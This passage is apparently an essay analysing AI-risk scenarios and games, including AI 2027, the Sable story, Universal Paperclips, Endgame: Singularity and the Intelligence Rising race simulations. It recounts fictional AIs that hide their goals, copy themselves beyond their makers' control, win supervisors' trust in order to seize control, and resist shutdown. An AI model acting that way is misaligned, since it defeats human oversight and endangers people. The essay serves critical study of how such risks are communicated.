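*AI 2027* reads more like a record of events than a set of guesses because it dates every event and mixes invented companies, OpenBrain and DeepCent, with real names such as the *New York Times*, the Defense Production Act and the Tianwan nuclear power plant. In the scenario's July 2027, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove. No known method could forecast those figures, or the 6–4 vote that decides whether humanity survives. Such details make the story more vivid but no more likely. The vote also gives the disaster a single decisive moment, as films tend to, because humanity would survive if two members changed sides. This exaggerates how much depends on one meeting, but it does show readers that institutions have choices.

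Precision also has advantages. Notes that open beside the story explain how a thief might copy a model, or how inspectors might check whether a country was obeying a treaty. Readers can skip these notes or argue with them, whereas a cinema audience has to follow the plot as presented. AI 2027 also handles Vinge's problem sensibly, by not making the plot depend on extraordinary abilities. Agent-5 is a brilliant politician, but AI 2027 says the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good as an ordinary corporate lobbyist.

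*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a nonfiction book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a short story in the middle. A company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable and sets it to work on unsolved mathematics problems. Sable realises that further training could change its goals, conceals what it is doing, and eventually runs copies of itself outside the company's control. It gets money, recruits human helpers and releases an engineered disease that causes cancer. Because people need its help to find treatments, they give it still more computing power. Sable becomes a superintelligence only near the end, shortly before everyone dies, so Yudkowsky and Soares hardly have to describe one in action.

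Sable's story isolates the argument about goals better than *AI 2027* does, because its plot doesn't depend on a Chinese spy or a divided committee. In exchange, it covers less of the systemic consequences. Governments matter little, and readers see less of why one company after another would take the same risk. The surrounding chapters make the general argument, so the story can serve as an illustration, whereas *AI 2027* presents its story as the forecast.

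### The problem of added detail

One objection to both stories is that long chains of events are unlikely. If a scenario has ten steps, each 80% likely once all the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole sequence is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The result depends heavily on the figure for each step, rising to 60% if each step is 95% likely and falling below 3% if each is 70% likely. But adding another uncertain step always lowers the total probability.

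Adding detail to a prediction can make people think it more likely, even though it cannot make the prediction more probable. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters, and they published the results in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second prediction cannot be more likely than the first, because it requires the same break in relations plus an invasion. Yet the average estimate was 0.47% for the prediction with the invasion and 0.14% for the one without it. The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine. *AI 2027* gives a cause for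 almost everything that happens in it, so readers may well think the scenario more likely than they should.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland agrees that vague statements are more likely to be true, but thinks it worth working out specific possibilities even when any particular one is improbable. He and his co-authors add that writing out the whole story made them notice questions they had missed, and that concrete predictions let others check later who was right. Yudkowsky and Soares instead say that they are guessing how the events in their story unfold but not how they end, much as one can predict that a far stronger chess player will win without predicting the moves.

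The last reply is correct but incomplete. The 11% is the chance of one exact route, and if ten mutually exclusive routes to the same outcome each had a 5% chance, that outcome would have a 50% chance. But a story follows only one route, so the argument that other routes lead to the same outcome has to come from elsewhere.

Asking which steps matter is also more useful than counting them. Either ending might still follow if China failed to steal Agent-2, but the race ending would not follow if OpenBrain's training had given Agent-4 the right goals. Whether people can read the models' reasoning matters nearly as much. In the story, AIs come to reason in long strings of numbers that people can't read. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that if the first AIs to automate research still thought in mostly honest English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and their story would be "importantly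 different and more optimistic".

Other writers have accepted the invitation in *AI 2027* to change a step in its scenario. *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, while *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) gives it two American competitors only one month behind.

### The forecast meets events

*AI 2027* contains enough figures for its predictions to be checked against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a self-assessment by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated in February 2026 that measurable progress in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the pace in the story. They later raised the estimate to about 75%, using data up to July. The scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion,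 slightly more than the $18 billion predicted for the leading company, while its valuation reached $500 billion several months later than in the story.

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category. Weighting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. They judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace, though they called one easy because it was already true when they wrote it. The race between companies was closer than they had expected, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts the leading American company's advantage at no more than about two months.

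The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The authors themselves estimated that AI's effect on the speed of research, which matters most for an intelligence explosion, was only 17% of the predicted level. One of them replied that the leading laboratories' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is evidence that customers find the systems useful, but it only indirectly measures whether those systems are accelerating research.

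The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have moved both earlier and later. The year in the title was the single most likely one for human-level AI, but the forecasters' medians, the dates by which they gave it even odds, ranged from 2028 to 2035. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 by publication. The difference between the most likely year and the medians, which a reader who remembered only the title would miss, first appeared in a footnote. A clarification was added to the introduction in November 2025 "to prevent misunderstandings".

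That December, *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, predicted that AI would fully automate coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had suggested. The following spring, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed little.

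The largest change came on November 10, 2026. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, had investigated the AI company Anthropic and estimated that its models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the recent acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. The forecasters all now expected a superhuman AI researcher, roughly an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers, to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed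 down.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that progress was behind schedule, because the 65% averaged many measures for 2025, while the new figure estimates how much AI was speeding up work at one company a year later. But the new figure is uncertain. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different assumptions, and it called AI's 80% share a guess. METR also removed from the public version the evidence for its view that faster growth in computing power could not explain the change.

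Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks it was right to shorten the timelines but that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. Unless developers act to slow down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

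## Games in which the player is the AI

In a handful of video games, the player is the AI and does the deceiving, whereas readers of *AI 2027* watch Agent-4 deceive its makers. A film about AI risk usually needs a hero who can beat the machine, and a novel needs an author who can suggest the machine's thoughts, but a game can let the player do the thinking. Because players have only human intelligence, the designer has to make the simulated world much easier to conquer than the real one.

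### Arguments made of rules

Persuasion through the rules of a game is called procedural rhetoric. Players learn a claim about how something works by acting within a system built on that claim, whereas a speech persuades with words and a photograph with an image. *The Rhetoric of Video Games* (Bogost, 2008) uses the term for both persuasion, which changes opinions or actions, and expression, which gets an idea across. A game about AI could succeed at expression but fail at persuasion if it gave players a clear idea of an indifferent AI without convincing them that anyone will ever build one.

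One of Bogost's examples is *The McDonald's Videogame*, a satire by the Italian art collective Molleindustria. The player runs a fast-food company's pastures, slaughterhouse, restaurant and head office. Land is limited, but the player can get more by bribing a governor or bulldozing rainforest. Campaigners then complain, and the player can deal with them through lobbying and public relations. Players find that they can't keep the business going for long without corruption, so they learn that the industry depends on it without a character having to say so.

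But players have learned what Molleindustria believes about fast food, since Molleindustria chose the rules. Bogost finds the same technique in *America's Army*, which the US Army released in 2002 to attract recruits. Players who turn a weapon on their drill sergeant are put in a cell, and players earn honour points for missions whose political purpose the game never discusses. Designers can build rules around a false claim as easily as a true one. A game in which an AI destroys humanity can therefore show how such a disaster might happen, but it is not evidence that the disaster is likely.

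### The paperclip thought experiment

The best-known game in which the player is an AI takes its plot from a thought experiment. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a superintelligence "whose sole goal is something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible. He first uses the example to show that a machine need not have human motives. Later in the paper, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a mistake in designing the machine's goals, and the machine converts the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

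Bostrom adds that the machine would not choose to become kinder, since a kinder version of itself would make fewer paperclips. By the same argument, an AI that started out friendly would have a reason to stay friendly. Bostrom applies this argument only to machines with one clearly defined top goal, and he notes that humans may not have such a goal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky told Adam Rogers of Wired that the idea of a paperclip-making AI probably came from a mailing list years earlier. The idea was meant to illustrate the orthogonality thesis, that great intelligence can go with any goal. Yudkowsky said nobody meant that a paperclip factory was likely to own the world's most advanced AI. Some critics reply that a machine that pursued only paperclips could hardly count as intelligent. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which likens the machine to King Midas, reports this objection but accepts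 that badly specified goals are a real problem in AI. The disagreement is partly about what "intelligence" means. If it includes good judgement about what is worth wanting, the critics are right, but a machine that lacked such judgement and was very good at achieving its goals would be just as dangerous even if we didn't call it intelligent.

### *Universal Paperclips*, from the first clip to the last

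Frank Lantz, the director of New York University's Game Center, released *Universal Paperclips* as a free browser game on October 9, 2017. He had started it to teach himself the programming language JavaScript and expected it to take a weekend, but it took nine months. His wife Hilary Lantz, a software designer, worked out the equations for its growth curves, and the designer Bennett Foddy made a display for its battles. Rogers reported that 450,000 people played it in the first 11 days and that most of them finished it. *2017*, a history of the game from 50 Years of Text Games, puts the eventual number of players at two million.

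*Universal Paperclips* is an incremental game, in which the player makes a number grow and buys upgrades that make it grow faster. The first screen shows a counter at zero and a button marked "Make Paperclip". Each click turns an inch of wire into a clip. The clips sell for 25 cents at first, and the player can cut the price to sell them faster, pay for marketing and buy more wire. Machines called AutoClippers soon make clips without any clicking.

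So far the game is a simple business simulation, and a new player will probably try to get rich. In Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk*, a critic describes having to unlearn that habit and put clips ahead of money. Players learn what a narrow goal is by discovering that money and everything else on the screen matter only for the clips they can produce.

In Universal Paperclips, the AI's human supervisors appear mainly as a number called trust. According to the Universal Paperclips Wiki, a fan-made guide, the player receives the first two units of trust after making 2,000 clips. The player uses one to add a processor, which performs operations, and the other to add memory, which stores them. The player then exchanges operations for upgrades that speed up production, and making more clips earns more trust. This is a small version of Good's intelligence explosion, except that humans have to approve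 each increase in computing power.

The clip counts at which the player earns trust rise from 5,000 to 8,000, 13,000, 21,000 and so on, each about 1.6 times the one before, but upgrades more than make up for this. Four of them add 25%, 50%, 75% and 500% to an AutoClipper's original speed, so a machine runs at 2.5 times that speed with the first three and 7.5 times with all four. Suppose a player with the first three upgrades has reached 89,000 clips and is making 100 a second. The next unit of trust, at 144,000, takes another 55,000 clips, or about nine minutes. The one after that, at 233,000, takes another 89,000. If the player has bought the 500% upgrade by then, production has tripled to 300 a second and the wait falls to about five minutes, as long as wire and customers don't run out.

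The player can also earn trust by helping humanity. The Universal Paperclips Wiki gives these prices, in which "creativity" and "yomi" are further currencies that the AI earns through spare computing time and simulated strategy tournaments:

| Project | Cost | Trust gained |
|---|---|---|
| Limerick | 10 creativity | 1 |
| Cure for cancer | 25,000 operations | 10 |
| World peace | 30,000 operations and 15,000 yomi | 12 |
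| Solution to global warming | 50,000 operations and 4,500 yomi | 15 |
| Cure for male baldness | 20,000 operations | 20 |

Curing baldness earns twice as much trust as curing cancer, which is a joke about human priorities. More seriously, the player cures both for the same reason, to gain the trust that the AI needs for its takeover. The last four projects supply 57 of the 100 units required, and a player who is still short can give the supervisors money. The first gift costs $500,000 and the next $1 million, and the price keeps doubling after that. Everything the supervisors could see would suggest that the AI was becoming more useful and more generous.

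The player spends 70,000 operations on HypnoDrones, which the game describes as "autonomous aerial brand ambassadors". The drones do nothing until the player spends 100 units of trust to release them. The game then displays a message saying that all of the Earth's resources are available for making clips. Yudkowsky praised this part to Rogers because the AI builds the drones but holds them back until it is ready, and because no long war with humans follows.

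The game's lesson in concealment is incomplete because the supervisors never inspect the AI's projects, grow suspicious or try to turn it off. Players learn to wait for the right moment, but they don't have to hide anything, and they never experience how having a task to finish gives an AI a reason to resist shutdown.

Money and customers no longer matter in the next phase. Drones gather matter and turn it into wire, factories turn the wire into clips, and solar farms power both. The player spends clips on all this equipment, giving up some now to have more later. A screen reproduced in 50 Years of Text Games shows 5.9 octillion grams of matter left, roughly the mass of the Earth, and drones gathering 4.8 quadrillion grams a second. At that rate they would need about 39,000 years to gather it all. But an upgrade available at 5,000 drones makes each one 1,000 times as effective, which cuts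 the wait to about 39 years, and more drones and upgrades reduce it to a length players will tolerate.

In Universal Paperclips, players seek resources on the scale of the whole planet. The player never gets an order to kill anyone, but the rules don't distinguish people from other matter. A reviewer quoted in 50 Years of Text Games pointed out that this means people can become paperclips too: "our bodies are made out of matter and so are paperclips."

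Leaving the Earth requires 5 octillion clips, 120,000 operations and a large store of energy. The player then builds probes that copy themselves, using 100 quadrillion clips for each, and decides how to divide their limited capacity among speed, exploration, copying, repair and other functions. In a later screen from the same history, a player's 2,385 launched probes have produced 77.6 octillion descendants, equivalent to about 85 doublings. The probes have explored only 0.0066% of the universe, but if the explored share keeps doubling, they will finish after 14 more doublings. This phase is the best evidence for the view Lantz gave in GamesBeat's *This clicker game lets you take over the world with paper clips*, that people are bad at grasping exponential growth by intuition and that a good clicker game lets them "feel the weight" of it.

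The probes' goals can also drift as they copy themselves. Of the 77.6 octillion descendants, 5.9 octillion, or nearly 8%, have undergone "value drift" and stopped working for the player. Once there are a million of these Drifters, they start to fight. An essay in Vice points out that the player now has to decide how far to trust the probes, as the supervisors once did with the AI. Bostrom's argument that an AI would protect its goal doesn't rule out such drift, because an AI that wanted to keep its goal could still fail to copy it accurately. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, Agent-4 builds a loyal successor. The game gives no cause for the drift, so players learn that a superintelligence might have an alignment problem of its own but not how it would arise.

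When the player has used up all the matter in the universe, the emperor of the defeated Drifters offers exile in a new one. Accepting restarts the game with a small bonus, such as 10% more demand for clips. A player who refuses wipes out the Drifters, then takes apart the probes, drones, factories, processors and memory for the last wire. The game then ends with about 30 septendecillion clips (a three followed by 55 zeros) and no means of making more.

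Whether a paperclip maximiser should accept exile to a new universe depends on whether clips made there count. If they do, it should accept, because a whole universe of fresh matter is worth far more than the scraps left in this one. If only clips in this universe count, it should refuse. The essay in Vice treats exile as a betrayal of the goal and self-destruction as loyalty to it, which is correct only in the second case. The instruction "Make as many paperclips as possible" does not specify which clips count. Designers of real AI face the same difficulty when an instruction that seems complete turns out to cover only the situations they thought of.

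### The pull of a worthless goal

In Y Combinator's *Frank Lantz* (2018), a podcast interview, Lantz says he started out wanting to make a clicker game and then realised that the paperclip machine was a perfect theme. People who play such games want a number to go up just because it is fun when it does. They pursue this goal intelligently, comparing prices, planning purchases and looking for bottlenecks, even though they would call it pointless if asked. Lantz told Rogers that this gives players first-hand experience of being "fully compelled by an arbitrary goal".

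Playing as an AI that makes paperclips can help persuade people who find it absurd that anything intelligent would devote itself to such a goal. A player who has stayed up late making paperclips has at least one example, their own, of an intelligent being pursuing a goal it does not respect. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, is easier to state, but a reader can accept it and still feel that a clever machine would choose a more worthwhile goal.

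The analogy is limited, however, because players care about clips only while they enjoy the game, and they can close the browser when they don't. Bostrom's machine has no goal except making clips, so it would never get bored, consider stopping or regret what it had done. Players feel something closer to a compulsion, which they can notice and regret because they have other goals.

*The Ontology of Incremental Games* (Schmalzer, 2019) compares the players' state with the "machine zone", a trance that slot-machine gamblers described to the researcher Natasha Dow Schüll, in which they lose track of their worries and even their bodies. It is hard to think about AI policy in a trance, and Lantz knew that absorption was not enough. He wanted players to become absorbed in the game and then "lean back" and wonder what else in their lives was like it. When the interviewer asked whether the average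 player learned such lessons, he replied, "Maybe I'm painting a picture of something that's not really happening."

Some players did step back from the game. The writer in Vice felt fear and grief while dismantling the AI, and a friend who had nearly used up the game's universe asked for a hand to hold. The reviewer in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Paperclips is a scary clicker game about an ambitious AI* saw demand for clips reach 886%, did not know what that meant for the world, and added, "I am just a computer." This is a fair description of indifference, which the reviewer reached by watching the only numbers on the screen.

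Others drew lessons that had little to do with AI. How-To Geek's *A clicker game about paperclips changed how I think about gaming* describes the surprise of finding that a clicker game could be good. A critic quoted by 50 Years of Text Games read the game as a parable of capitalism, in which markets already act as an intelligence that nobody controls. The Vice essay ends by discussing markets, governments and media companies that pursue a target until doing so defeats their purpose. These readings are reasonable, and Lantz invited some of them, but they mean that finishing the game, or even being moved by it, does not show that someone has understood AI risk.

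### What the rules leave out

*Universal Paperclips* differs most from current AI in where the goal comes from. The player's AI makes paperclips because its makers wanted paperclips, and it goes wrong by pursuing that goal too thoroughly. Today's leading models get their aims from training, which may not produce the aims their developers intended. Yudkowsky's own account of the paperclip machine in Wired is closer to this. In his version, the makers lose control of the goal as the AI improves, until its goal is to make tiny molecular shapes that happen to look like paperclips. Players therefore learn that a badly chosen goal is dangerous, but not that an AI might end up with the wrong goal even if its developers chose a good one.

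The game has almost as few people in it as the thought experiment. Schmalzer points out that the screen shows only what helps to make clips, so humanity appears as a percentage called "Public Demand" and vanishes when it is no longer useful. This conveys the AI's indifference very well, but it also leaves out anyone who might have acted differently. The supervisors have no names, arguments or doubts, the player buys control of the biggest rival company for $1 million, and no government takes part. The player therefore sees the disaster as the AI would, without learning which human decisions would have prevented it.

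Alberto Roldán, a filmmaker who was writing a screen version of *Universal Paperclips*, wanted to bring the AI's human supervisors back into the story. He told the *New Yorker* that a film needs "characters who feel like it's their story" and that the supervisors would resemble today's technology billionaires, according to a passage quoted under Jayson_Virissimo's *The Unexpected Philosophical Depths of the Clicker Game Universal Paperclips* (2019). His version might explain the supervisors' failure better than the game does. It would also bring back the kind of human drama that led earlier filmmakers to give their machines human motives.

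Not every player feels like the AI. After a few hours, Rhizome's critic felt more like an amateur researcher lending computing power to an AI in a box so that it could rehearse an extinction. Schmalzer thinks the game does teach people to think like a computer, but agrees that buttons and readable text keep them at a distance, because a computer would not need a screen to communicate with itself. The researcher's position may be more instructive, since a person who keeps clicking because the next upgrade is so close resembles a developer under commercial pressure at least as much as a superintelligence.

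Rhizome's critic also doubts the plot, arguing that an AI clever enough to take over the world could surely work out what its makers meant, and would probably keep humans as a useful resource. The orthogonality thesis answers the first objection, since an AI could understand its makers' intentions perfectly and not care about them. The second objection is stronger early in the game, when the AI still depends on people to buy clips and supply processors. It is weaker once machines can do everything that people do, which is about when the takeover happens in the game.

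### Hiding, and building

*Endgame: Singularity*, which EMH Software wrote in 2005 for a contest to make a game in a week, covers the concealment that Lantz left out. The player is a newly self-aware AI that has to hide from journalists, scientists, the authorities and the public. The player can use computing power to earn money, which buys more computing power, or to do research, which opens up better equipment, more remote hiding places and stronger security. Processors used for hiding don't earn money, so players have to weigh growth against the danger of discovery.

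The rules of *Endgame: Singularity* give players a better idea of why a weak AI might conceal what it can do. A reviewer for Play This Thing found that, with a good strategy, the growth in computing power felt "chillingly like" a very fast intelligence explosion. But the story begins with a machine that becomes self-aware and wants to survive, as Skynet does, rather than with a harmless task that goes wrong. It ends when the AI leaves physical reality behind. Players learn from *Universal Paperclips* why an AI might want to take over and from *Endgame: Singularity* why it might hide that goal, but neither game connects the two.

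A newer browser game, *The Choice Before Us*, puts the player on the human side. According to its creator in *A browser game about AI safety*, players win by building "Tool AI", which is limited in scope and helps people instead of replacing them. As the AI becomes more powerful, the buttons and displays may stop working properly. The creator designed this to make misalignment feel "real and a little unsettling, not abstract". In *Universal Paperclips*, every button works as labelled because the player and the AI want the same thing. Faulty controls give players a sense of what the AI's supervisors in that game would have faced, though some players will probably mistake them for a bug. The creator calls *The Choice Before Us* a game, not a simulation, with some accuracy given up for fun.

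### Warning or entertainment

Winning as the AI could weaken the warning, because players of *Universal Paperclips* work for hours towards the end of the world and feel satisfied when they get there. When Rogers got stuck, Lantz suggested a cheat, and Rogers used it to release the HypnoDrones and destroy humanity. The slogan for the paid phone version, "You won't be able to stop", advertises the compulsion that the game is supposed to make people think about.

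Bogost had already seen players enjoy a system he meant as a criticism. In 2010 he made *Cow Clicker*, a parody of manipulative Facebook games in which players could click on a cow once every six hours. Schmalzer reports that it drew more than 50,000 players within a few months and that many of them played it without irony. The rules expressed Bogost's argument clearly enough, but people who liked them ignored it. This is somewhat less likely with *Universal Paperclips* because it has an ending, which *Cow Clicker*'s routine lacked. Players who refuse exile have to take apart everything they have built, which makes the emptiness of the goal hard to miss.

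The game also gave journalists an occasion to explain the argument. Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* used it to tell readers that a superintelligence could endanger humanity without opposing it. The article explained the argument to an audience the game had attracted, much as Stephen Hawking and his colleagues did with *Transcendence*. People who played without reading about the game had only its rules and a few lines of text to learn from.

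No controlled study appears to have tested what people learn from any of these games. The published reactions come mostly from professional writers, several of whom already knew Bostrom's thought experiment, so they can't be taken as representative of two million players. Researchers could randomly assign people to play *Universal Paperclips*, play an ordinary clicker game such as *Cookie Clicker*, or read Bostrom's two short passages, then ask them all why an AI with a harmless task might resist being turned off. If the *Paperclips* players did no better than the readers, the game would have added nothing to their understanding beyond what the passages provide.

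The nearest available evidence comes from a game about a different subject, bias in AI image generators. *"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy Through Reflections on Prompts* (2025) compared players' understanding before and after the game. Scores rose significantly, and 73.8% of the assessments of players' understanding were accurate afterward, including those of people who were right from the start. Players' confidence also rose, from 4.2 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale. But about 7% of novices and 6% of self-described experts began with no view and ended with a wrong one. Another 10% of novices had no view before or after, compared with 1% of experts. If games about runaway AI work in a similar way, they will do most for people who already know a little about the argument, and some of the others will miss it.

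## Games about rival companies and governments

In some games, the players run companies or governments that are racing to build advanced AI, and the danger comes from what they do to one another. *Universal Paperclips* has little room for such competition, since the player can buy the biggest rival. Competitive games are well suited to showing systemic consequences, which films tend to cut because such consequences have no antagonist. A player who drops safety work to keep up with a competitor feels the pressure to do so and can't blame the result on a villain.

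### A race in numbers

Suppose four labs each choose to be careful or fast. Each careful lab adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that ruins everyone, and each fast lab adds 10. If there is a disaster, no lab gets anything. Otherwise, the labs split a prize of 100, with each fast lab getting three times as much as each careful one.

If all four are careful, the chance of disaster is 8% and each lab's share is 25, so each can expect 0.92 × 25 = 23. If one lab goes fast, the chance of disaster doubles to 16%, but that lab has 3 of the 6 units of weight and takes half the prize. It can expect 0.84 × 50 = 42, while the others get 14 each. The full set of choices looks like this:

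| Other labs going fast | Expected payoff for a careful lab | Expected payoff for a fast lab |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 42 |
| 1 | 14 | 28.5 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 20.4 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 15 |

Going fast is better for a lab in every row, so each lab does it whatever it expects from the others. All four end up with 15 instead of 23, and the chance of disaster is 40% instead of 8%. The labs could all understand this table and still go fast, because a lab that is careful on its own gets only 6.8.

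A promise to be careful doesn't help, because a lab gains by breaking it. A fine of 20 for going fast would help, because going fast never gains a lab more than 19. But inspectors have to find the labs that are going fast, and if they catch only half of them, the fine has to be more than 38. The hard part of an agreement is therefore checking that the other labs are keeping it.

A reader can work through this example in a few minutes. Players of a game with similar rules may start out planning to be careful, see a rival pull ahead, and change their minds. This is also procedural rhetoric, but the rules describe competitors' incentives instead of a machine's goal.

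### *Intelligence Rising*

The best-documented game of this kind is *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise in which a facilitator runs the simulated world. It grew out of a July 2017 experiment by Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

For its first two years, the game had hardly any rules. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) explains that players chose their own roles, such as a president, a general or the head of a charity, and could attempt anything. The facilitator decided what happened, sometimes using random numbers. A game lasted four to eight turns, each covering a year or two. Players were supposed to be realistic but not too cautious, so about one in ten of their actions was meant to be something they thought their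 character had only a 10% chance of doing. One game, with three players as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, ended in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment, a universal basic income and Chinese plans for a small city on Mars. Human-level AI had reportedly arrived, and insiders were between 25% and 75% confident that it was safe.

Games this free were hard to compare, and their outcomes depended heavily on the facilitator's idea of how the world works. Avin and colleagues therefore designed a version with eight fixed roles: the Chinese president and defence minister, the American president and defence secretary, and the chief executives and AI lab heads of Tencent and Alphabet. They also added a technology tree, a chart of technologies in which players must develop earlier ones to unlock later ones. Each organisation had a limited amount of AI "talent" and rolled one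 die for each unit it assigned to a project. A measure called "world chaos" tracked the harm AI did during the game, including hype that distracted governments from inequality and climate change. The designers found that many players had some idea of what an American president cares about, but fewer knew what the head of an AI lab does.

After two design workshops in Oxford and a move online during the pandemic, the game settled into a form with four teams, usually of two or three people each. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, the teams negotiate and then commit to actions without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator resolves all the actions at once. Each team gets two policy actions, such as a treaty, a visa scheme or a spying operation, which it describes in its own words. It also divides its research capacity among projects on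 the technology tree. It can keep either kind of decision secret. Teams have a budget and three kinds of power (soft, hard and cyber), which affect whether their actions succeed.

The tree has two lanes, one for AI that models language and the world and one for AI that learns by acting in complex environments. "Radically transformative AI" is at the fourth and highest level, and would change life as much as farming or the steam engine did. New products can have harmful side effects, called "concerns", which reduce global stability if nobody deals with them. When a team deploys the most advanced AI, a roll of the dice decides whether it is safe. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but all the teams can lose in the same game.

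### What happened in 43 games

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025; preprint October 2024) combines what three facilitators learned from 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. The facilitators had filled in record forms for only 17 of the games. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who hadn't run any of the games, gave each facilitator the forms from their own games. Each facilitator independently listed answers to three questions, including one about recurring storylines and strategies. The three then sorted their answers together and identified 12 clusters of recurring events.

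When research was public, the companies almost always began to race. They spent a lot of time telling governments that AI safety mattered, while putting most of their research capacity into making AI more capable. Near the end, they either rushed to catch up on safety or tried to get others to pay for it. Most players secretly acted against their public statements. In the paper's example, Microsoft signs a treaty against advancing AI before the safety research is finished, then continues advancing it in private.

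The Chinese government and its technology company usually acted as one team, often sitting at the same table although nobody had told them to. American companies much more often bargained with their government and acted without its knowledge. Government players mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. Some were still working on misinformation and data rules while the companies were automating jobs on a large scale or pursuing the most advanced AI.

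Races often became violent at the end. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader, for example with a cyber operation to stop or steal its research. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan to take over its chip factories. Cutting off the chip supply tended to slow AI development without stopping it, and made the rivals trust one another even less.

More than one team often reached the most advanced AI on the last turn. Each then rolled separately for safety, and a single failure was enough to lead to a bad ending. If three teams each had an 80% chance of a safe system, the chance that all three were safe would be 0.8³, or about 51%. Stories about one inventor and one machine leave out this consequence of racing.

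Players agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly in only a few games. The facilitator then secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one with substantial research capacity chose to cheat. The better endings generally came from early trust-building and treaties with strict checks, as one would expect from the example of the four labs.

No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered the choice in almost every game and many players already knew about AI safety. In some games, players did agree to pause earlier, before the technology was ready, and these games often went better. This is limited evidence that restraint has to come early, because players had much less to lose than real executives would. A team that delays on the last turn gives up its chance of winning, and nobody dies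 if it deploys and the dice go against it.

### Findings that were already in the rules

Several of the patterns follow at least partly from how the game works:

| Recurring pattern | Rule that encourages it |
|---|---|
| Governments fall behind companies | Companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early |
| The United States finds it harder than China to nationalise AI companies | American attempts have to pass extra checks that represent opposition in Congress or the courts |
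| American policy changes abruptly | A dice roll helps to decide an American election every two turns |
| Rivals find it hard to share success | Each team has its own conditions for winning |

These patterns may all be realistic, but the games can't confirm them, because the designers put them there. The facilitators of Gruetzemacher and colleagues' game also designed it and wrote the paper, and they acknowledge "pushing narratives in particular directions". The three are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they compared notes throughout, so their recollections aren't independent.

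The players weren't typical either. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where interest in AI risk is unusually high. Most players came from Europe or the United States, so the finding that China tended to act more predictably and responsibly than the United States mainly reflects how Western players imagine China. The game also leaves small companies in the background, although the paper acknowledges that startups have produced many of the best AI systems.

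The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would experience rapid change. They later found that the game's pace was closer to what happened than their own expectations were. That doesn't show that the game is also right about how presidents would respond.

Some independent evidence supports using role-play in forecasting. Avin and colleagues cite experiments in which people who acted out a conflict together predicted the real decisions much more accurately than people who only tried to imagine themselves in the other side's position. But the researchers in those experiments could compare the predictions with what the real parties had decided, which nobody can yet do for the last stage of an AI race.

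Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that many players seemed to become more humble about their ability to plan, more aware of cybersecurity and computing power, and better at seeing why other actors behave as they do. The researchers call these "facilitator impressions" and say that a separate study will use surveys and interviews.

The caution is justified, because recollections are a poor measure of learning. Facilitators are more likely to remember players who announced a change of mind than players who left quietly unconvinced. Without answers from before the game, we can't separate what players learned from what they already knew, which in these groups was often a lot. The paper also suggests that playing often works better than abstract discussion, but no comparison group spent the same hours discussing the subject.

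Players tended to talk about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms in the first couple of turns, and about catastrophe by the end. They may have changed their minds, but the shift is weak evidence that they learned anything, because the technology tree puts the most dangerous AI at the end and anyone who kept playing had to talk about it. A player who left more worried than before would not necessarily understand the risks any better.

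### A shared risk counter in *Civilization V*

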